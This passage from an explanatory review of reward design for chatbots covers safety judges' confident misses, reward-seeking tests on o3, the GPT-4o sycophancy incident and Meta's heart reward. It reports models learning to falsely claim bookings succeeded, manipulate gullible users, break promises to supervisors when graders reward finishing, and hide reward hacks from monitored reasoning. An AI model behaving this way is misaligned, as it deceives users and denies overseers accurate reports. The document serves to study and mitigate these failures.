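With the penalty, the gold score also rose from 3.52 to 4.38, so the gap did not close merely because the proxy score fell. Clipping the reward helped a little, but much less than removing the specific fault. However, the method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of each kind of hacking, and Beigi and colleagues tested it on the kinds they had supplied. They acknowledge that this limits its use against hacking nobody has anticipated.

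Baldo and colleagues look for new kinds of hacking during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and can add one undesirable habit to a list. A smaller model checks every reply against the list, and each match subtracts 0.5 points from the reward. The counselling chatbot trained this way ended with a MindEval score of 3.80, compared with 3.37 for the one trained on the reward model alone. Its average for ethical and professional conduct late in training was 4.32, compared with 3.98. The largest gain, from 2.52 to 3.66, was in natural communication, which many of the penalties targeted.

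Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs to its training data in which the worse reply showed one of the listed habits, then trained a new chatbot with the revised reward model. The chatbot's MindEval score again rose and then fell as the reward increased, and most of the habits it developed were new.

### What a transformation that keeps the ranking cannot correct

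The sigmoid preserves the reward model's ranking of replies, so it would have no effect on best-of-n sampling, where a system writes several replies and keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, it changes how strongly training pushes the policy toward replies that the reward model overrates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible replies. The starting model writes the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model ranks the third one first.

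Suppose the three replies lead the reference by 1, 0 and 4 points, with the worst reply scoring highest. Under a KL penalty of weight β = 1, the optimal policy chooses the worst reply 37% of the time, and average quality drops from 0.74 to 0.66. If the leads are passed through a sigmoid and β is reduced to 0.23, the policy still favours the first reply over the second about as strongly, but it chooses the worst reply only 8% of the time, and average quality rises to 0.79. At β = 0.05, however, the worst reply's share is 86%, because the sigmoid reduces the faulty score's advantage without removing it, and a low enough β still lets that advantage dominate.

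Wang and colleagues' experiment on overoptimization shows how much a policy's behaviour depends on which replies the reward ranks highest. They asked their trained policies about studies, laws and towns that do not exist. Policies trained on a reward model that gave higher scores to confident detail invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. The rate was only 17% to 30% for policies trained on a second reward model, which gave higher scores to replies that appeared diligent, but these policies also avoided answering 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions, typically by explaining how to look the answer up. Capping either reward would not change which kind of reply it ranked highest.

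Correcting the ranking requires information that the reward model lacks, such as Beigi and colleagues' hacked examples. Wang and colleagues got this information from occasional audits, which replaced the proxy's score with the gold model's and penalized the policy if the proxy had overrated the reply. With the average penalty held constant, auditing 20% of replies gave a win rate about 4 points higher than auditing 2%.

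### How a sigmoid treats gambles and rare harm

A reward transformation that keeps the ranking of replies can still change the ranking of policies, as it did for the steady and erratic booking agents. Suppose a steady assistant always scores 1 point above the reference reply, while a bold one scores 6 points above it half the time and 2 points below it the other half.

| | Average lead | Average reward after the sigmoid |
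|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 0.73 |
| Bold | 2 | 0.56 |

The bold assistant scores higher under the unshaped reward, and the steady one scores higher under the sigmoid. This is an improvement if the 6-point leads come from hacking, but if they come from excellent answers, the sigmoid has discouraged those answers. The change in ranking matters when a policy cannot choose its outcome, for instance because it uses one style for many prompts or because the result depends on the user. A policy that could choose freely would give the 6-point reply every time under either reward.

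The sigmoid is also flat at the bottom, which is a safety concern. A reply that scores 5 points below the reference gets a reward of 0.007 and one that scores 20 points below gets practically zero, so a disastrous reply is penalised hardly more than a poor one. Suppose a careful assistant always scores 1.9 points above the reference, while a careless one scores 2 points above it in 99% of its replies and 20 points below it in the other 1%, which are dangerous. On average, the careful assistant leads the reference by 1.90 points and the careless one by 1.78, but after the sigmoid the careless one has the higher average reward, at 0.872 compared with 0.870.

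Fu and colleagues would not have seen this problem in their experiments, because they trained on general instructions and helpfulness data, and their judge considered ethics as one of five aspects of overall quality. Their results show that a bounded reward can keep a chatbot coherent and useful for longer, which is only indirect evidence about harm. To limit harm as well, a designer could apply the sigmoid to the quality score and then subtract a separate penalty for harm. In the example, a penalty of 0.25 for each dangerous reply is enough to rank the careful assistant first again, provided that a judge recognises every dangerous reply.

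## Audits of harm that a safety judge misses during training

No safety judge recognises every harmful reply, so some harm goes unpenalised during training. Training may still reduce that harm, because a policy that learns to refuse the requests its judge recognises as harmful may also refuse similar ones. Training may instead shift the policy towards harmful replies that the judge misses. The judge's scores improve in both cases, so an audit needs labels from a source that is not used in the reward.

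### An early report of over-training

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an Anthropic chatbot to be harmless without human labels for harm. A language model used a short list of written principles to choose between pairs of replies, and these choices trained the preference model that supplied the reward. Paid workers preferred this chatbot to ones trained on human labels for harm. When trained for too long, however, the chatbot became overly harsh with people who made harmful requests, or added stock reassurances, such as telling users that they were valued, to most of its replies to them. A measure that counts only dangerous replies would not detect either problem.

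Training on the judging model's probabilities worked much better than training on the same verdicts rounded to 0 or 1. When the judging model reasoned in writing first, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and the chatbot's replies became more extreme. Bai and colleagues got better behaviour by limiting those probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6. They observed this while developing one chatbot, and did not measure how these choices affected the harm that the judging model missed.

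### Harm that passes with high confidence

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on that measurement. The main judge, Jev, is a commercial model that answers a fixed question with a probability instead of text. In this experiment, it gives the probability p that a reply is harmful. Such judges are cheap, and the verdicts for a whole training run cost about $2.

Teams often send a cheap judge's uncertain cases to a stronger and more expensive one. Lee and colleagues define confidence as

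c = max(p, 1 − p)

and count a verdict as uncertain if c is below 0.93, which means that p lies between 0.07 and 0.93. A harmful reply that scores 0.03 would never reach the stronger judge. They call such a reply a confident miss.

An audit before training tested the safety judge Jev on 267 replies that people had labelled harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of them (11.2%) and never confidently flagged a harmless reply. Two open safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, missed similar numbers. Each missed about half of the 30 replies Jev had missed, although independent errors would have produced an overlap of about three with Llama Guard. A second classifier would therefore catch far fewer of Jev's misses than its own accuracy suggests. A stricter threshold of 0.99 lowered the misses to 1.9%, but it would have sent 63% of all replies to a stronger judge instead of 19%. A newer version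 of Jev still missed 29.

### The share of harm and the amount of harm

Lee and colleagues used GRPO to train two small chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each run had 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight replies per prompt. About 40% of the prompts were harmful, and for these the reward was 1 − p. The rest were ordinary instructions and harmless requests that sound dangerous, and for these the reward was 1 minus Jev's probability that the reply was a refusal. They ran each main setting twice, with different random seeds.

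Two other models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, labelled the replies for measurement only. With either of them as the reference, Lee and colleagues tracked two quantities:

share = confident misses / harmful replies

amount = confident misses / all replies to harmful prompts

The table gives the main Llama run, with Qwen3Guard as the reference, per 10,000 replies to harmful prompts.

| | First 50 steps | Steps 150 to 299 | Change |
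|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 1,030 | 300 | −71% |
| Confidently passed by Jev | 148 | 54 | −64% |
| Flagged or uncertain | 882 | 246 | −72% |

Harmful replies that Jev passed fell from 1.48% of all replies to 0.54%. Their share of all harmful replies rose from 14.3% to 18.1%, but only because the harmful replies that Jev caught declined a little faster. The rise in share alone would suggest that the policy was learning to exploit the judge, but both kinds of harm became much rarer.

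Eleven runs used Jev's probability as the reward, including some with a different learning rate or KL penalty and some with an added reward for helpfulness. By Qwen3Guard's labels, the amount of passed harm fell in all 11, although the fall was within the margin of error in four. The share rose in nine. By gpt-oss-120b's labels, the amount fell in ten.

Rounding the reward reversed the result. In two more Llama runs with the same judge and question, the policy got a reward of 1 if p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Passed harm rose from 2.4% to 3.9% in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other.

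These models still looked safer on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, where the attack success rate fell from 28.7% before training to 16.3% and 16.7%. The improvement was probably real, since total harm also fell during training, slightly in one run and by about a third in the other. But a larger share of the remaining harm was the kind that Jev passes, so Jev's scores increasingly overstated the progress. The 0-or-1 reward in WaltzRL also made its model much safer, but a count of unsafe replies on a benchmark would not show whether a similar shift occurred there.

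### Why rounding the reward matters

Suppose the policy writes eight replies to a harmful request, and the judge's probabilities of harm, p, are 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.40. If these probabilities are rounded, all eight replies earn a reward of 1, so the policy learns nothing from this prompt. If the reward is 1 − p without rounding, the rewards run from 0.98 down to 0.60 and the advantages from about 0.85 to −2. Training then favours the replies that the judge scores as safest.

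On Llama, the binary reward gave all eight responses the same score in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, which left those groups without a training signal. Using the probability as the reward lowered this to 70% to 75%. Many of the remaining groups with equal scores probably consisted of eight near-identical refusals. On Qwen, only 40% of the groups had no signal when the probability was the reward.

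Using the judge's probability of harm instead of its rounded verdict matters even when the judge clearly passes every reply. Suppose seven refusals score 0.01 and one harmful reply scores 0.05. Rounding gives all eight the same reward. If the reward is instead one minus the probability, the refusals earn 0.99 and the harmful reply earns 0.95, which GRPO's normalization converts to an advantage of −2.6 for the harmful reply. The judge wrongly passes that reply, but training still discourages it because its reward is lower than the refusals'.

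If one refusal is replaced with a harmful reply that the judge detects and scores at 0.90, the binary reward gives the confident miss an advantage of 0.38, the same as a refusal. The graded reward, which uses the judge's probability directly, gives the miss 0.26 and a refusal 0.40. Training makes the miss more likely in both cases, but with the graded reward it reinforces refusals more than the miss. Rounding is like an extreme version of the reward caps described earlier, because it discards every difference between scores on the same side of the threshold.

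Another cause may be the balance between harmful and harmless prompts. Under the binary reward, harmful prompts gave the policy a learning signal in only 8% of their groups, while the reward for answering harmless requests stayed graded. This could make a policy more willing to comply in general. Both binary-reward runs refused fewer of XSTest's harmless prompts than the original Llama did (4.8% and 2.8%, compared with 8.0%), though the graded-reward runs also refused slightly fewer.

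Lee and colleagues also mention that rewards vary more within the binary groups that carry a signal, with a standard deviation of 0.41 compared with 0.06. This is a weaker explanation because their version of GRPO divides by that standard deviation.

The evidence against rounding the judge's probability to 0 or 1 comes from two runs of one model. When gpt-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, replaced Jev and gave 0-or-1 verdicts on harmful prompts, missed harm rose in both Llama runs and fell in both Qwen runs, but every change was within the margin of error. The clearest increases under the binary reward were limited to medical and mental-health requests, where they reached 5.2 and 6.7 points by Qwen3Guard's labels. Increases on other requests were about 1 point, within the margin of error. Labels from gpt-oss-120b showed no clear change on the health requests. Lee and colleagues did not test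 rewards with three or five levels, which might keep most of the benefit of a probability.

### Refusals and thin answers

The table shows results for the trained models at the end of each run, with the two seeds side by side. OR-Bench-Hard is a difficult subset of OR-Bench. The last column is the share of comparisons on general instructions in which a judge preferred the trained model to the original.

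| Model and reward | HarmBench attack success | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard | Wins against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Llama, probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Llama, binary | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| Llama, probability and helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Qwen, original | 24.0% | 17.9% | 50% |
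| Qwen, probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
| Qwen, probability and helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

Both models became less useful when the probability was the only reward. On harmless prompts, the reward depended only on whether the model refused, so a thin answer got the same reward as a good one. Llama's average answer shrank from 444 tokens to 183 in one run and 283 in the other.

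To correct this, Lee and colleagues had Jev rate each answer to a harmless prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They divided the rating by 4 and subtracted the probability of a refusal. This raised Llama's quality above the original model's, although its answers stayed shorter. Qwen regained most of the quality it had lost.

Over-refusal is the larger unsolved problem. The training prompts included borderline requests, and the reward penalised refusing them, yet Qwen still refused between 27% and 77% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts. With the helpfulness term, the rate fell from 77% to 27% for one Qwen seed but rose from 48% to 70% for the other. On Llama, over-refusal was higher with the term than without it. The seeds differ so much that two runs per setting cannot establish the size of these effects.

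The final training step can also be unrepresentative of the run. In the second Llama run with the probability reward, the attack success rate was 1.3% at step 200 and 15.3% at step 300. In a run that used gpt-4o-mini's verdicts, the rate reached 73% at step 100, far above the original model's, and dropped to 1.7% by step 200. Lee and colleagues recommend testing several saved versions of a model, which matters more here than the choice between two similar rewards.

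### When the auditors disagree

The reference judges also miss some harm. Two further Llama runs used WildGuard's probability as the reward instead of Jev's. The amount of harm that WildGuard passed stayed at about 0.2% by Qwen3Guard's labels, but it rose in both runs by gpt-oss-120b's labels. The rise was clear in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%.

Most of the replies behind this rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such replies unsafe. Llama's results on StrongREJECT, a separate benchmark of harmful requests, also worsened in both runs, which supports gpt-oss-120b's judgments. The audit would have found nothing wrong if Qwen3Guard had been its only reference. The result also shows that a graded reward alone is not enough to prevent harm in replies that a judge rates safe.

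Two human annotators labelled 200 replies from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs trained on Jev's probability. Sixty of these were replies that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for only 13.3% of those 60. On this evidence, the reference judges overstate the number of confident misses by a factor of seven to nine.

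The human labels are also uncertain. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.21, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No confident miss received a harmful label from both annotators. If a harmful label from either annotator counts, the share labeled harmful rises from 13.3% to 33.3%.

Most of the replies on which the judges disagree are also hard for people to classify. The main finding, a fall from 1.48% to 0.54%, concerns replies that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe and Jev passed, many of which may have been harmless. The annotators read only replies from the end of training, so their labels cannot show whether misses that people would call harmful became more or less common.

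The safety judge confidently passed ten replies that were harmful according to the final human label, and stronger judges helped little. gpt-4o-mini flagged none of the ten, and two much newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each flagged the same one. The annotators disagreed about all ten, so the judges may have been right to pass some of them.

The stronger judges were more useful where Jev was uncertain. On those cases, gpt-4o-mini caught seven of nine harmful replies but flagged 58% of the harmless ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight and flagged 26%. Using gpt-4o-mini for uncertain cases during training increased over-refusal on Llama without a clear gain in safety. Lee and colleagues therefore advise reserving such judges for monitoring.

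### Models that act on what they expect a grader to reward

A policy can learn to produce harm that its judge misses without representing the judge, because training reinforces whatever scored well. A more capable model might also work out what its grader probably rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. The study is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar risks.

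Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows its developers' intentions and one that follows the grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To distinguish the two, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles, papers and textbooks in which the grader rewards one thing and the developers prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy with the two preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same tasks.

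Suppose the feature f is a particular way of writing a loop in code. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the measure as

grader gap = rate of f when the grader rewards f and the developers oppose it − rate of f when the grader opposes f and the developers want it

If one copy uses f in 70% of its programs and the other in 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with its developers would have a negative gap. Training only one copy would not rule out other explanations, such as the documents having merely made f more familiar.

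The documents also avoid the risk that models will recognise a prompt as a test when it simply states the grader's preference. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and submitted the code the user preferred. In another, a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and a version of OpenAI's o3 answered 4 when asked for a random odd number.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run for capability, with no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from the early versions to the late ones. Gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. In a test of honesty, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then cannot finish the task without it.

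| Version of o3 | Promise broken, grader rewards finishing | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Even without the documents, the late version broke the promise close to 87% of the time. The documents in which the grader rewards finishing therefore hardly changed its behaviour, and nearly all of the gap comes from the other copy, which became honest once it learned that honesty earned reward. A developer who saw only that copy's 9% would overestimate how well the model behaves when it expects a different grader.

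To validate the measure, Højmark and colleagues also applied it to models with known tendencies. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its grader gap on one feature of coding style from 33 to 86 points. Three more versions were each trained to flatter a different party: the user, the grader or the developers. On a set of short programming tasks, each version showed the largest gap in favour of the party it was trained to flatter.

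*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, in which the effect did not appear. The kind or amount of training may explain the difference. The late version of o3 also had not been through the safety training that a released model receives.

A safety penalty might teach a reward-seeking model little beyond what the grader checks. A booking agent that loses points for false claims of scarcity could learn not to mislead customers, or it could learn only that someone checks for this particular claim, and it would pass the check either way. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety training carried over to new situations less well when the model was more aware of its graders. They also doubt that training in a wider range of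 situations would solve the problem, because a model that predicts the grader correctly in each one still earns full reward.

### Whether adding reward terms encourages this

More varied training might even make reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as trying to satisfy the grader.

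To see why in a simplified case, suppose a useful habit starts out ten times as common as reasoning about the grader, and every training step multiplies the weight of each strategy it rewards by 1.01. If training runs for 1,000 steps in one environment where both strategies work, both grow equally and the habit stays ten times as common. If the steps are spread over 100 environments that each reward a different habit, each habit is reinforced for ten steps and its weight grows by about 10%. Reasoning about the grader works in every environment, so it is reinforced for all 1,000 steps and its weight grows about 20,000-fold.

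*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with an earlier toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is diverse enough. Real training is more complicated because habits carry over between environments, and reasoning about a grader uses tokens and can go wrong.

These arguments concern the variety of environments, and neither work tests the effect of adding a reward term for dialogue. That effect probably depends on how the term works. A single toxicity penalty that applies to every reply adds little variety, and a policy can avoid it with one habit. Rules that differ by type of request, such as those of Mu and colleagues, are closer to a varied environment, because a policy earns more reward if it can tell which rule applies. But a model that understands the reasons for the rules would earn just as much as one that only recognizes which rule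 applies, so the reward alone cannot determine which one training produces.

There is also evidence that added rewards can have the intended effect. OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits into a model's broader post-training. The model became more truthful, transparent and open to correction, and did better on dozens of evaluations, including tests of reward hacking and deception. Some of the improvements extended to domains and grading methods not included in the training, even when the added data came from a single domain, and they persisted under adversarial pressure. These results are hard to explain if the model learned only the preferences of particular graders, but easier to explain if it learned to behave well wherever it expects a grader to reward it. A contrastive test like Højmark and colleagues' could check for the second possibility.

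## Evidence from deployed assistants

Very large numbers of people use released chatbots for purposes that nobody scripted, so companies' accounts of these products can show how a reward affects real users, including effects that no test was designed to find. These accounts are weaker evidence of what caused an effect, because companies usually release several changes at once and seldom publish the effect of each.

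### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the rollout on 25 April. The problem was clear by 27 April, and engineers changed the model's system prompt that night as a stopgap. On 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

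The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory (the information ChatGPT keeps about a user), and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

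A new term can change which reply wins even if the old terms stay exactly as they were. Suppose a user plans to leave a steady job to sell homemade jam and asks what the chatbot thinks. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and a flattering one 0.6. Users' ratings favour the flattering reply by 0.9 to 0.5. If the ratings have weight w, the totals are

candid: 0.8 + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6 + 0.9w

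The candid reply wins as long as w is below 0.5. At w = 1 it loses by 1.3 to 1.5.

OpenAI also wrote that each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, and similar arithmetic shows how such changes can fail together. At w = 0.3 the candid reply still leads by 0.08. Suppose the changes to memory and data each reduce this lead by 0.05. Each of the three changes alone leaves the candid reply ahead, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.02.

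These numbers are invented, and OpenAI published no real ones. It called its explanation an early assessment and reported no ablation, which would retrain the model without one of the changes to measure that change's effect. The incident shows that the update as a whole made the model sycophantic, but not whether the ratings were the main cause or a minor one.

OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

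The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the new reward used. An audit that reuses the judge from training has the same weakness. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users asking for harmful content, but a sycophantic reply can harm a user who asked for nothing dangerous. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI said it would add one and would block future releases over behaviour problems even when the A/B results looked good.

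### One reward at three weights

Meta ran a controlled comparison, which OpenAI's account lacks. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight of one reward. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. The varied reward was based on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about one message in 1,000 receives a heart, so the team trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which replies would get one. The team then randomly assigned real users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

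| Weight on hearts | Hearts from live users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from a reward model, not users. As with any preference score, the size of the drop means little, but its direction is clear. The safety score also fell, by similar amounts in both trained versions. Han and colleagues nevertheless write that the method raises hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety.

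Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, which caused part of the conflict with safety. Filtering such examples out of its training data barely helped, and the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. But the team applied the safety reward only to prompts written to provoke harm, and the hearts reward only to prompts from ordinary use.

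The replies stayed about the same length but became more cheerful, and they contained more exclamation marks and about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight also learned to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes turn after turn, without the satisfying conversation that usually comes before a farewell. Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one.

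This habit also makes the 28% hard to interpret, because Han and colleagues counted hearts per prompt. Suppose 1% of ten-prompt conversations end with a heart, a rate of 0.1% per prompt. If the chatbot shortens these conversations to eight prompts and the same share end with a heart, the rate rises by a quarter even though no more users are pleased. A warmer tone probably explains some of the actual increase, since the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

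The 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 37% for the larger gain and about 1% to 19% for the smaller one. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one person may send many, so the true intervals are wider and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

The experiment shows that a reward for users' reactions can by itself change a chatbot's personality, and that the side effects grow with the reward's weight. It did not test whether the model, like GPT-4o, agreed with bad ideas. Han and colleagues suggest that future work reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, a form of the gate described earlier.

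In some products, charming the user is less likely to earn good feedback. Cursor, a company that retrains its coding assistant on live user reactions, reported an A/B test in which the assistant's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Even so, Cursor considers reward hacking especially acute in this kind of training, because the model can exploit flaws anywhere in the live system. Chatbots that give personal advice rarely have a check as concrete as whether users kept the code.

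### When a few users reward bad advice

An earlier laboratory study showed that training on ratings can produce much worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now old model, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book travel with a tool that returned an error. The user could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating when the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In other tasks, it learned to leave out the risks of harmful choices and to endorse extreme political views.

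Williams and colleagues then varied the share of users who would reward bad advice. In a task modelled on therapy, only 2% of users were "gameable", meaning they rated the model highly for encouraging a harmful habit. The model learned to encourage the habit in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The gameable users' descriptions included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without those hints.

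This could look like progress in an A/B test. Suppose the 2% of users who are gameable approve of 40% of honest replies and 90% of harmful ones, while other users see no difference. Overall approval rises by 1 percentage point, so the harmful model scores higher. A reviewer who reads 100 conversations, each from a different random user, has a 13% chance of seeing none of the affected people. Public benchmarks also missed the harm in the experiment, since the model's sycophancy and toxicity scores did not change after training with 2% gameable users.

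Mixing examples from standard safety datasets into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the benchmark scores, which made the model look safer than it was.

The second was a filter, which used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful before the model could learn from them. This often helped, though none of the four versions was consistently best. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter could remove only the tactics it could detect, so the model still learned subtler ones from the remaining conversations.

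A language model simulated the users in these tasks, and most conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues call one of their tasks unrealistic, but they argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies. They found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The GPT-4o incident and Meta's experiment have since shown that real users' feedback can also make a chatbot behave in ways its designers did not want. Neither shows that a released chatbot treated vulnerable users differently, because the published results are averages over all users or over types of conversation. Meta's largest gains were in companionship and relationship support, so those conversations would be a sensible place to look for such a difference.

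### Rewards against flattery and false success

After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster model, a drop of 64%. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

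The live results make it unlikely that the model had only learned to do well on the test conversations. They are weaker evidence if the same grader labelled both the test and live replies, because both measurements would miss any flattery the grader does not detect. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the reward may not explain all of the improvement.

OpenAI used another reward to reduce false claims of success, the failure that Williams and colleagues had produced with their broken booking tool. It gave GPT-5's reasoning model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, sometimes because tools were disabled or returned errors, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish. The table shows the share of deceptive replies in later tests.

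| Test | o3 | GPT-5 reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

These are large improvements over o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. But the tests closely resemble the training tasks, and the two models again differ in more than one reward. Together with the booking experiment, the results suggest that a model can learn either to lie or to be candid in the same kind of situation, depending on whether the reward comes from a user who cannot see the error or from a developer who caused it.

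GPT-5 was also the first release trained with a reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety, an approach Yuan and colleagues had tested. In difficult multi-turn conversations based on real use, its faster model handled requests for illicit advice significantly better than GPT-4o, which OpenAI credits to the new training, but it did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. A single average over all types of harm would have hidden these differences. Staff who reviewed the replies about exploitation judged the violations to be of low severity.

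Later releases came with more measurements from real use. In October 2025, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental-health experts to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. It reported that the update reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. This reduction reflects the whole update, so it cannot be attributed to a particular reward.

Before releasing GPT-5.5 in 2026, OpenAI took real conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, replaced the last reply in each with one from GPT-5.5, and labelled the results automatically. This method tests the new model on a realistic mix of requests without exposing any user to it. It does not show how a conversation would have developed with the new model, because the user's earlier messages responded to the old one. If a new chatbot flattered people into riskier plans over ten turns, a test that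 replaced only the tenth reply would miss most of the effect.

### A reward for one personality that changed the others

A reward can also affect conversations in which the developer never applied it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. OpenAI trained its models with a reward for the playful style of "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. Over several releases, the models began to mention goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as in other replies.

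The Nerdy personality's instructions called for playful language, which explained only part of the pattern. OpenAI compared training replies to the same task that did and didn't mention goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the replies that mentioned them higher. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although replies without the instructions never received the reward. OpenAI's explanation is that the habit transferred, and that reusing the model's own replies as training examples reinforced it.

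OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too, so OpenAI added an instruction against it in Codex, its coding tool.

This is better evidence of a cause than the GPT-4o account, because OpenAI identified one reward and showed that it favoured those words. But OpenAI investigated after the fact and had no second model trained in the same way without the reward. Kim and Kumar saw a similar spread from harmful requests to harmless ones. A designer who rewards a stern tone towards people asking for criminal advice should therefore check whether the chatbot has become sterner with everyone else.

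### Training pressure on written reasoning

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an analysis from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) of what happens when training acts on the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Google examined an existing small run that was not part of any released model, and measured reward hacking on tasks, not harmful conversation.

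During the run, the model's use of words related to hacking fell by 61%, while features of its solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the use of these words stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

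If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted the words would have seen a large improvement even though hacking had increased.

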